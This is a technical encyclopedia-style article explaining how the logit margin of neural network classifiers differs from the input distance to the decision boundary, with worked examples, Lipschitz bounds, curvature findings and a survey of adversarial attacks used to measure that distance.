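# Logit margin and distance to the decision boundary in neural networks

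## Two quantities called margin

In machine learning, the margin of a classifier, a function that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes, can mean either of two quantities. The logit margin is how far the score of the right class is ahead of the next highest score. The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier give a different answer. For the simplest classifiers, which separate two classes by a flat surface, one quantity is a constant multiple of the other. This is not true of deep neural networks, where a photograph can have a large logit margin even though a barely visible change would cause the network to misclassify it.

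The shared name has caused some confusion. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn that the output and input versions are "very different" despite their similar names. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) identify a third usage, the distance measured at one of the network's inner layers. Using "logit margin" for the scores and "input distance" for the input distinguishes the two main quantities.

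### Scores, confidence and the decision boundary

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers $x$ as input (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to every number, often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logits $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$, and the network's decision is the class with the largest logit.

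The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A network's confidence usually means its largest softmax probability. This probability depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, write the logit margin of an input $x$ with correct class $y$ as

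$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x)$$

The logit margin $m$ is positive exactly when the network classifies $x$ correctly. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the predicted class instead of the correct one, so its margin is the gap between the two largest logits and is never negative. The two versions agree on correctly classified inputs. With two classes, the confidence in the correct class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 1 gives 73% confidence and a margin of 5 gives 99.3%. With more classes, this expression is an upper limit on that confidence.

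The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. To speak of a distance to it one needs a way of measuring the size of a change $\delta$ to the input, and the literature mostly uses two. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, standard in work on small photographs, allows every pixel value to move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, all of them at once. For a correctly classified input, the input distance in a norm $p$ is then

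$$d_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) = 0$$

The logit margin is in units of score, and one pass through the network computes it exactly. The input distance is in units of pixel brightness, and finding it requires searching over all possible changes to the input, which is intractable in general for deep networks.

### The linear case

Suppose the classifier has no hidden layers, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, $z_k(x) = w_k\cdot x + b_k$. The gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ is

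$$g_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)\cdot x + b_y - b_j$$

Adding $\delta$ to the input changes this gap by $(w_y-w_j)\cdot\delta$, whatever $x$ happens to be. To reach a tie, the change has to cancel the gap, so the only question is how short a $\delta$ can do it. Hölder's inequality supplies a limit:

$$|(w_y-w_j)\cdot\delta| \le \|w_y-w_j\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The norm with subscript $q$ is the dual norm of the one with subscript $p$. It measures the largest change in a weighted sum that a step of length 1 can produce. The $L_2$ norm is its own dual; the dual of $L_\infty$ is $L_1$, the sum of absolute values. It follows that $\|\delta\|_p$ is at least $g_j(x)/\|w_y-w_j\|_q$, and some step attains this minimum. In $L_2$ the step runs straight back along the weight difference. In $L_\infty$ it moves every coordinate by the same amount, each against the sign of its weight. The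 input distance is the smallest such value over all rivals:

$$d_p(x) = \min_{j\neq y} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_q}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same formula for linear classifiers and bases its attack on it. For an input with two coordinates, a weight difference of (3, 4) and a score gap of 10, the $L_2$ distance is 10/5 = 2 and the $L_\infty$ distance is 10/7, about 1.43. Lowering both coordinates by 1.43 reduces the gap by 4.3 through the first weight and 5.7 through the second.

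With two classes, the denominator is a single fixed number, so the logit margin is proportional to the input distance. With three or more classes, the denominator depends on the rival class, and the class with the second-highest score may not be the one whose region is nearest. If the correct class leads rival B by 2 with a weight difference of norm 1, and leads rival C by 3 with a weight difference of norm 6, the logit margin is 2 (against B), but the nearest boundary is the one with C, at a distance of 0.5. The two margins are strictly proportional only if all the weight differences have the same norm.

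### Multiplying every logit by ten

Multiplying all the logits of any classifier, linear or deep, by 10 makes every logit margin ten times larger. In a neural network, this only requires multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 10. Confidence also rises, for example from 73% to 99.995% for an input with a margin of 1 in a two-class problem. The decision boundary stays where it was because logits that were tied before are still tied afterwards, so every input keeps its class and its distance to the boundary. In the linear distance formula, the 10 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

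ReLU networks offer many more ways to change the logit margin without moving the decision boundary, because $\max(0,ct) = c\max(0,t)$ for any positive $c$. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights of any one layer by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c$, so doubling the weights of all ten layers of a ten-layer network multiplies its logit margins by 1,024. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that rescaling inside a ReLU network also changes the distance from a point's inner representation to the boundary, but not the point's classification. The input distance does not change, because the pixels keep their scale.

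A logit margin of 12 is therefore uninformative about distance without the network's scale, and comparing raw logit margins between two networks is close to meaningless. But rescaling multiplies every input's logit margin by the same factor, so within a single network, inputs with larger logit margins may still be further from the boundary.

### Why depth breaks the proportion

That guarantee fails in a deep network because the factor changes from input to input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so among inputs that activate the same units, the logits are linear, with weights specific to that region. The linear formula holds within a region, with the gradient of the score gap (its rate of change as the input changes) in place of the weight difference, but the next region has a different gradient.

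One ReLU unit is enough to show the effect. Let the input be a single number $x$, let the second class have a logit of 0, and let the first have the logit

$$z_1(x) = x - 11\max(0, x-10)$$

The gap rises with slope 1 up to $x=10$ and then falls with slope 10, reaching zero at $x=11$. The boundary points are 0 and 11.

| Input | Logit margin | Input distance |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 5$ | 5 | 5 |
| $x = 10$ | 10 | 1 |
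| $x = 10.5$ | 5 | 0.5 |

The first and last inputs have the same logit margin, but their distances to the boundary differ by a factor of ten. The middle input has twice the logit margin of the first but a fifth of its distance. Knowing the local slope as well does not always give the correct distance. At $x=8$ the logit margin is 8 and the slope is 1, so the linear formula puts the boundary 8 away, but it is actually 3 away, beyond the bend.

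The same dependence appears in general form in *Neural Expansion* (2026), a preprint on how networks generalize. It derives the distance to the boundary in a chosen direction as the sum of the logit gap and a curvature error term, divided by the difference between the two classes' rates of change at that input. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) noted earlier that a large output score need not imply a large margin at the input, and bounded the input margin using the score and properties of the network's weights or derivatives. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to training methods that use the logit margin as a stand-in for distance.

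In a deep network, the logit margin can still be proportional to distance in one place, the last layer. That layer is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, so the linear formula gives the distance from an input's features to the decision boundary in feature space. Ngnawé and colleagues show that if the weight differences between classes all have the same norm $C$, the logit margin is exactly $C$ times that distance. However, an attacker who alters pixels can change the features only through all the earlier layers.

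### The first adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that, in practice, an input can have a large logit margin and still lie very close to the decision boundary. They searched for the smallest change, in $L_2$, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimization method. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

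Their clearest results are on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each and brightness between 0 and 1. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. Distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or about 1.6 in $L_2$ norm, reduced its accuracy on the training digits from 100% to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network. The boundary is close in particular directions, which random noise mostly misses. For AlexNet, a much larger network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was only 0.0065.

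A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the field's best-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the training loss, which training minimizes, with respect to every pixel value, kept only the signs, multiplied them by 0.007 and added the result to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, and labelled the pattern of signs alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The step of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale, and the altered photograph looks the same to a person.

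Because these percentages come from a softmax, they give lower bounds on the gaps between logits. At 57.7%, the panda logit exceeded every other logit by at least 0.3. At 99.3%, the gibbon logit exceeded every other logit, including panda's, by at least 4.9. A change too small to see therefore shifted the gap between the two classes by more than five units. The network also gave the wrong answer much higher confidence than it had given the right one.

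### Clean error and robust error

Networks like these had low test error, and that was the puzzle. The usual figure, called clean error when there is need to distinguish it, is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong as they stand. Robust error at a size $\epsilon$ is the share for which some input within $\epsilon$, in a stated norm, gets a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the rest:

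$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \text{share of test inputs with } m(x) > 0 \text{ and } d_p(x) > \epsilon$$

Clean error depends only on the sign of the logit margin, while robust error depends on the distance from the input to the decision boundary. A classifier with low clean error can have robust error near 100%.

A linear model can also have low clean error and high error under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear two-class model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean error was 1.6%, but its error rose to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. A change of that size is visible, although people can still read the digits. Because the model is linear, no other attack within the same limit can do more damage, so 99% is the model's robust error. This means that for 99% of the digits, the score gap in favor of the correct class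 was less than a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights.

Robust accuracy is less certain for deep networks. A successful attack proves that the boundary is near, but a failed attack may have missed a nearby boundary, so attacks can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. The estimates can still be very low. Xu and colleagues began a 2023 experiment with a network, partially trained in the ordinary way, that had 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the link between distance and robust accuracy on a range of networks trained to resist attack. They estimated the input distance of each test image and calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had a distance above 8/255 in $L_\infty$. They then compared this share with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack, a standard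 set of attacks, gave at the same limit. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.48 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

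## Why a small input change can close a large logit gap

Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the gap between the panda and gibbon logits by more than five units without changing any input value by more than 0.007. The gap must therefore have changed very quickly with the input. Its rate of change is the gradient of the logit difference, which relates changes in pixel brightness to changes in the gap. In a network with many thousands of inputs, this gradient can be very large overall even if the network is barely sensitive to any single input.

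### The first-order estimate

Let $g_j(x)$ again be the gap between the logits of the correct class and a rival $j$, and $\nabla g_j(x)$ its gradient. For a small change $\delta$,

$$g_j(x+\delta) \approx g_j(x) + \nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, so the argument for linear classifiers works again with the gradient in place of the weight difference:

$$d_p(x) \approx \min_{j\neq y}\frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}$$

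When the class with the second-highest score is also the nearest one, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient with respect to the input. For a margin of 10, the estimated distance is 10 where that norm is 1, and 0.01 where it is 1,000.

The denominator has to be the gradient of the logit gap, not of the training loss, because the loss is almost flat wherever the network is confident. In a two-class problem, the loss gradient is the negative of the gap's gradient multiplied by one minus the confidence, which is 0.000045 at a margin of 10. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that in networks trained long past the point of lowest test loss, the loss gradient at inputs far from the boundary became so small that the computer often rounded it to zero.

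*Neural Expansion* uses its formula for the distance to the boundary in a chosen direction to derive a lower bound on that distance. The bound is the logit margin minus $R$, divided by the sum of the absolute rates at which the two competing logits change. Here $R$ is the error of the linear prediction at the boundary, summed in absolute value over all the logits. If $R$ is larger than the margin, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. $R$ also depends on the network's behaviour at a boundary point whose location is still unknown.

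### Following the gradient along the path

An exact statement is available, and it needs the gradient everywhere between the input and the boundary. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt$$

If $x+\delta$ lies on the boundary with class $j$, the left side is zero, so the integral has to cancel the whole gap. Applying Hölder's inequality at every point of the path gives

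$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{g_j(x)}{\int_0^1 \|\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\|_q\,dt}$$

The denominator is the average size of the gradient along the straight line from the input to the boundary. The boundary can therefore be close to a photograph even if the network is nearly flat there, provided the network becomes steep a short distance along that line.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves this inequality for classifiers with continuous gradients. The gradients of ReLU networks are not continuous, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows that a straight line through the input space of such a network splits into finitely many pieces with a constant gradient on each. The integral then becomes a sum over the pieces.

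We can check the inequality on the one-unit network from the previous section, whose gap rises with slope 1 up to $x=10$ and then falls with slope 10. At $x=8$ the gap is 8, and the nearest boundary point is $x=11$. The path between them covers two units at slope 1 and one unit at slope 10, so the average slope size is 4 and the inequality gives a distance of at least 8/4 = 2. The true distance is 3. The bound is lower because the gap widens over the first two units, but the inequality counts that stretch as if it helped close the gap.

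### A guaranteed distance from a Lipschitz constant

As it stands, the inequality requires the path to a boundary point that is still unknown. Hein and Andriushchenko get round this by replacing the average gradient with an upper limit on it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which a change in the input can be magnified in the output, and for the gap $g_j$ it equals the largest dual norm that $\nabla g_j$ takes. A global constant covers all possible inputs. A local constant covers only the inputs within some radius $R$ of $x$, a region written $B_p(x,R)$. For every choice of $R$,

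$$d_p(x) \ge \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\neq y}\frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{u\in B_p(x,R)}\|\nabla g_j(u)\|_q}\right\}$$

The bound is capped at the radius $R$ because the limit on the gradient applies only inside the ball. $R$ can be chosen to give the best bound. For linear classifiers, the bound equals the true distance.

In the one-unit network, the global Lipschitz constant is 10, which guarantees a distance of only 0.5 for the input $x=5$. Within a radius of 5 the slope is always 1, so the local constant guarantees the full distance of 5. At $x=8$, the global constant guarantees 0.8 and the best local choice guarantees 2. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that a good robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and the transitions alone would set its global constant.

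Many calculations use one constant $L$ for the whole list of logits, so that $\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, show that then

$$d_2(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The factor of $\sqrt2$ arises because the gap is the difference between two logits. If the logit vector moves a Euclidean distance of 1, the gap can shrink by at most about 1.41, which happens when the correct logit falls by about 0.71 and the competing logit rises by the same amount. The factor disappears when $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap itself, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's version.

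Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant $L$ of a large network, so the usual method is to find an upper bound for each layer and multiply the bounds. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the result is for a convolutional network with ordinary training. The computed bound was about 39.9 times their estimate of the true global constant, which was 1.13 times the local one. The distance to the adversarial examples they found was 1.82 times what the local constant implied. Together, these factors make the guaranteed distance roughly an eightieth of the distance at which an attack succeeded. The estimates came from searching for large gradients, so the true constants may be higher, but most of the looseness clearly comes from multiplying the layers' worst cases, which need not occur together for any real input. Hein and Andriushchenko also found the layer-by-layer global bounds too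 loose, and their own local bounds were up to 8 times smaller. A large logit margin therefore guarantees very little distance in an ordinary network. The guarantee is more useful in networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

### How many small weights add up

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the large gradient to the number of inputs. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $w$, and an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by $\epsilon w n$. This drop grows in proportion to $n$, even though each input still moves by only $\epsilon$.

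Suppose a linear two-class model classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1. Every weight in the score gap has size 0.2, some positive and some negative, and the gap at a given photograph is 10, which a softmax would turn into 99.995% confidence. The $L_1$ norm of the weights is 3,072 × 0.2 = 614.4, so the $L_\infty$ distance to the boundary is 10/614.4 = 0.0163, or about 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The $L_2$ norm is 0.2 × √3,072 = 11.09, so the $L_2$ distance is 0.90. Because all the weights have the same size, the same change is the shortest path to the boundary in both norms. It moves every input by 0.0163 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Each input's change lowers the gap by only 0.0033, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 10.

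How the distance to the decision boundary changes with image size depends on how the weights change. If each weight keeps its size, doubling the number of inputs halves the $L_\infty$ distance and divides the $L_2$ distance by $\sqrt{2}$. If training instead holds the $L_2$ norm of the weights fixed, the $L_2$ distance no longer shrinks, but the $L_\infty$ distance can still shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. High dimension therefore explains $L_\infty$ attacks better than $L_2$ attacks.

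For the panda photograph, a step of 0.007 shifted the gap by more than five units, so the gradient of the gap must have had an average $L_1$ norm of at least 740 along the path. GoogLeNet's input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so an average sensitivity of 0.005 per number is enough to produce that norm.

### Random and chosen directions

Random noise usually changes the score much less than a chosen change of the same length. In the 3,072-weight model, a step of length 1 in a random direction changes the score by zero on average, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the change is the $L_2$ norm of the weights divided by √3,072, which is 0.2. Raising the standard deviation to 10 takes a step of length 50, which is √3,072 ≈ 55.4 times the worst-case length of 0.90.

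A length of 50 is close to the longest change possible for such an image, which is 55.4, the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one. Noise that strong makes the photograph unrecognizable. If the noise keeps to 0.0163 per input but its signs are random, the score typically moves by 0.18 instead of 10. A network can therefore keep its prediction under any random noise a person would tolerate, yet change it when a faint pattern is chosen to move the score.

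Training with random noise doesn't fix this weakness, because the noise's effects on the logit gap mostly cancel across pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with noise added to every pixel. Their one-step attack caused 89.4% errors on a network trained without noise, 86.2% on one trained with noise of the attack's size and random sign, and 90.4% on one trained with noise drawn evenly from the attack's allowed range.

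The square-root rule applies to flat boundaries, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested whether it also holds in deep networks. They considered attackers who can change the input only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. Such a subspace captures about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the length of any fixed weight vector, so for a linear classifier the shortest successful change should be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the unrestricted one. They proved a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. When $m$ is a hundredth of $d$, the condition requires the boundary to bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is about 500 times the input's distance from the boundary.

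Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, two small ones and two trained on ImageNet, using random subspaces with between 1/100 and 1/4 of the input dimensions. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. Results for single images varied more, with standard deviations of up to 0.34. The agreement supports treating the boundary as flat, at least on average over random subspaces. It also shows that an attacker can shorten the distance considerably with only a few directions to choose from. On the ImageNet networks, the distance to the boundary along a single random direction is about 400 times the worst-case distance, but along the best combination of ten random directions it is only about 125 times.

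### The shape of the boundary near data

A random subspace mostly misses any small set of special directions, so the boundary could be flat on average and still bend sharply along a few such directions. The curvature of a surface in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a flat surface has zero curvature. The sign of the curvature indicates which way the surface bends.

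Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed the curvature of two networks' decision boundaries in every direction at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the large majority of directions, the curvature was close to zero. The boundary bent noticeably in only a few directions, with negative curvature stronger than positive, and these directions were largely the same from image to image. The researchers extracted them from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along them near other images.

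The networks were also weakest along the most curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of an input change's length lay within the 200 most curved directions. The share was 0.25 for random noise, as expected by chance for 200 of 3,072 dimensions, but 0.64 for adversarial changes in one network and 0.60 in the other. A large, constant gradient alone does not explain this link between curvature and weakness. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a related pattern, in which the shortest paths to the boundary from different images have strongly correlated directions and together span only a low-dimensional part of the input space.

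Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They say that earlier curvature estimates contained errors, and they checked their own formula on simple shapes. Using 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and two network designs, they searched for the boundary point nearest each image, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions too. This contradicts the early suggestion that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets.

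The search's fifty orthogonal directions to a nearby decision boundary also count against a purely linear account. Pixel limits aside, the search would find only nine such directions for a linear classifier with ten classes, because the score gaps depend on the input only through nine weight differences and each step eliminates one. Finding fifty means that the gradient changes direction as the input moves. Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined, and it was much larger in the subspaces their attack had found than in random ones.

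Their distances, like those from any attack, are upper estimates. They also counted only boundary points with legal pixel values. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a point, so the boundary may be further away, or out of reach, in the rest. The training method affected both distance and curvature far more than the network's design or test accuracy did. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs, moved the boundary away and flattened it. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a normalized measure of curvature was more than a thousand times lower after robust training than after ordinary training.

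### How far the linear account holds

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their evidence was the frequent success of their one-step attack, which would be exact for a linear two-class model, and plots in which the logits followed straight segments along the attack direction. But if the logits were close to linear within the allowed range, taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each would add little.

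*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compares one-step and twenty-step gradient attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255. The network still classified 38.0% of test images correctly after one step, but only 0.2% after twenty. So for more than a third of the images, a decision boundary lay within the limit but a single gradient step did not cross it. After further training on adversarial examples, the network classified 61.0% correctly after one step and 56.9% after twenty. The linear estimate was thus much better for the network once it had been trained to resist attack.

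They also worked out how curvature corrects the estimate, using a two-class problem and a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to reach the boundary, $a$ the $L_2$ norm of the loss gradient and $\nu$ the largest curvature of the loss. The shortest change that crosses the boundary has a length of at least

$$\frac{a}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{a^2}}-1\right)$$

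As $\nu$ approaches zero, this becomes $c/a$, the first-order estimate. With $c=a=1$, the length is 1 when the loss has no curvature, 0.5 at a curvature of 4, and 0.25 at a curvature of 24. The value is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction, and the two tend to align. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. However, the softmax adds curvature to the loss even when the logits are linear, so the curvature of the loss overstates that of the score gap.

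Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then penalized curvature during training, without using adversarial examples. Accuracy under a twenty-step attack at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Stronger attacks might lower both robust accuracies, but a gain of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that linearity causes the vulnerability. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Goodfellow's argument concerns the size of the gradient, which can be large even in a perfectly linear model, while Moosavi-Dezfooli's concerns how much the gradient grows between the image and the boundary. In an ordinary network, both the gradient's size and its growth reduce the distance to the boundary.

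Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every bend a straight line crosses in a ReLU network, and used it to reject the assumption of linear behaviour around test images on several networks. But a path can cross many bends while the gradient hardly changes, so the difference between one step and twenty is better evidence of non-linearity. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) relies on that difference when it names local non-linearity as a critical factor. The paper's explanation is that the set of inputs a network treats as one concept has far too many dimensions. It also disputes the idea that networks fail only on inputs unlike natural images, because other researchers have found adversarial examples among natural-looking ones.

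Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only that changing robustness changed superposition, so it remains open whether superposition causes the weakness in networks of practical size. If it does, it would explain the large gradients, but the distance formulas would stay the same.

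## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

Explanations of adversarial examples have to be tested against measured distances to the decision boundary, but no method computes these distances exactly for networks of practical size. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that finding the smallest change that alters a network's decision is NP-hard. Researchers therefore bound the distance from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the boundary must lie between the original input and the misclassified one. A lower bound requires a proof that no change up to some size alters the decision. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, so most published distances are the lengths of the shortest successful attacks found.

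### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the first-order estimate repeatedly. At the current point, it computes the gap between the original class's logit and each other class's logit, divides each gap by the dual norm of that gap's gradient, and picks the class with the smallest result. It then moves to where the linear estimate puts the boundary with that class. The gradient is different there, so it repeats these steps until the predicted class changes. The estimated distance is the length of the total change to the input.

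Take a two-class problem with the score $x_1^2+x_2^2-1$, which is positive outside a circle of radius 1 and negative inside it. From the point (2, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. DeepFool's first three steps are:

| Step | Position before | Score | Gradient length | Step length | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | 0.975 |
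| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 | 0.9997 |

Every step falls short because the score flattens as the point approaches the circle. The totals approach 1 from below, so none of them is an upper bound on the distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02 to push it across the boundary. Here that gives 1.0197, a valid upper bound that is about 2% too long.

The circle is an easy case because the path runs straight to the nearest point. With the score $x_1^2+4x_2^2-1$, the boundary is an ellipse. From (2, 1), DeepFool moves to (1.65, 0.30), then (1.24, 0.00), and ends near (1, 0), 1.41 from the start. The nearest boundary point is (0.93, 0.18), 1.35 from the start. DeepFool misses it because each step heads for the boundary nearest to the current point, without accounting for the distance from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge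 that the method is greedy and may not find the minimum.

DeepFool was still a large improvement in 2015. On GoogLeNet, its average change was 0.19% of the image's $L_2$ length. The one-step gradient attack needed 4.7%, partly because it used the same step size for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool is also fast, which makes it convenient for measuring distances repeatedly. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, use it to track the average distance during training. When it fails on an image, they add Gaussian noise to the image and try again until it succeeds.

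### Attacks that search for a shorter change

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack treats the length of the change as something to minimize from the start. In general form, its objective is

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p + c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\big)$$

The first term is the length of the change, and the second is the logit margin, which is positive while the network is still right. With $\kappa=0$, the second term vanishes once the input crosses the boundary, so moving further does not lower the objective. A positive $\kappa$ favors a wrong answer with a margin of at least $\kappa$, which lengthens the change.

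The constant $c$ sets the weight of the margin relative to the length, and it has to be chosen for each image. In the circle example, the minimum stays at the starting point for any $c$ below 0.25. At $c=0.3$ it lies a third of the way to the boundary, and from 0.5 upwards it lies exactly on the boundary, at the true distance of 1. But a much larger $c$ makes the objective so steep that an optimizer with finite steps tends to jump back and forth across the boundary. The attack therefore runs repeatedly to find a good $c$, which makes it slow.

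Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB, uses DeepFool's linear estimate but also pulls each step towards the original input. At each iteration it finds the nearest linearized boundary, then projects both the current point and the original input onto it, keeping pixel values within their legal range. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original's projection is the current point's distance to the linearized boundary divided by the sum of both points' distances to it, capped at 0.1 (0.05 for ImageNet). FAB then extends the step slightly, by 5% on small images, to help it cross the boundary.

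Once the network misclassifies the new point, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues from there. After a fixed number of iterations, it finishes with a short search along the line between the original input and the best adversarial example. On the ellipse, one backward move and one weighted step from DeepFool's end point (1, 0) lead to (0.976, 0.100), which is across the boundary and 1.364 from the original input. The true distance is 1.346, so this removes about three quarters of DeepFool's overestimate.

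*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which updates the change to the input and a limit on its size separately. Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it sets the limit to the change's current size plus a first-order estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. After that, it lowers the limit by a small fraction whenever the current point is adversarial and raises it by a small fraction otherwise. Between these adjustments, it takes a step that lowers the logit margin and cuts the change back to the limit. The adjustments get smaller over time, so the point settles on the boundary. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, FMN doesn't need to search for $c$.

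The measured distance can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Pintor and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had trained on $L_\infty$ attacks on handwritten digits. They found a median $L_2$ distance of 4.22 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, 1.71 with DDN (a method FMN builds on), and 1.23 with FMN. All three are upper bounds on the true median, so the Carlini-Wagner result was at least 3.4 times too large.

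### Pass or fail at a fixed radius

Many researchers fix a radius, usually 8/255 in $L_\infty$ for CIFAR-10, and test whether an attack can change the network's answer within it, without measuring the distance to the boundary. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps that raise the loss and moves the input back inside the radius whenever it leaves. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, counts an image as robust only if four attacks fail at the chosen radius: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a version of FAB aimed at particular wrong classes, and a random search that uses no gradients.

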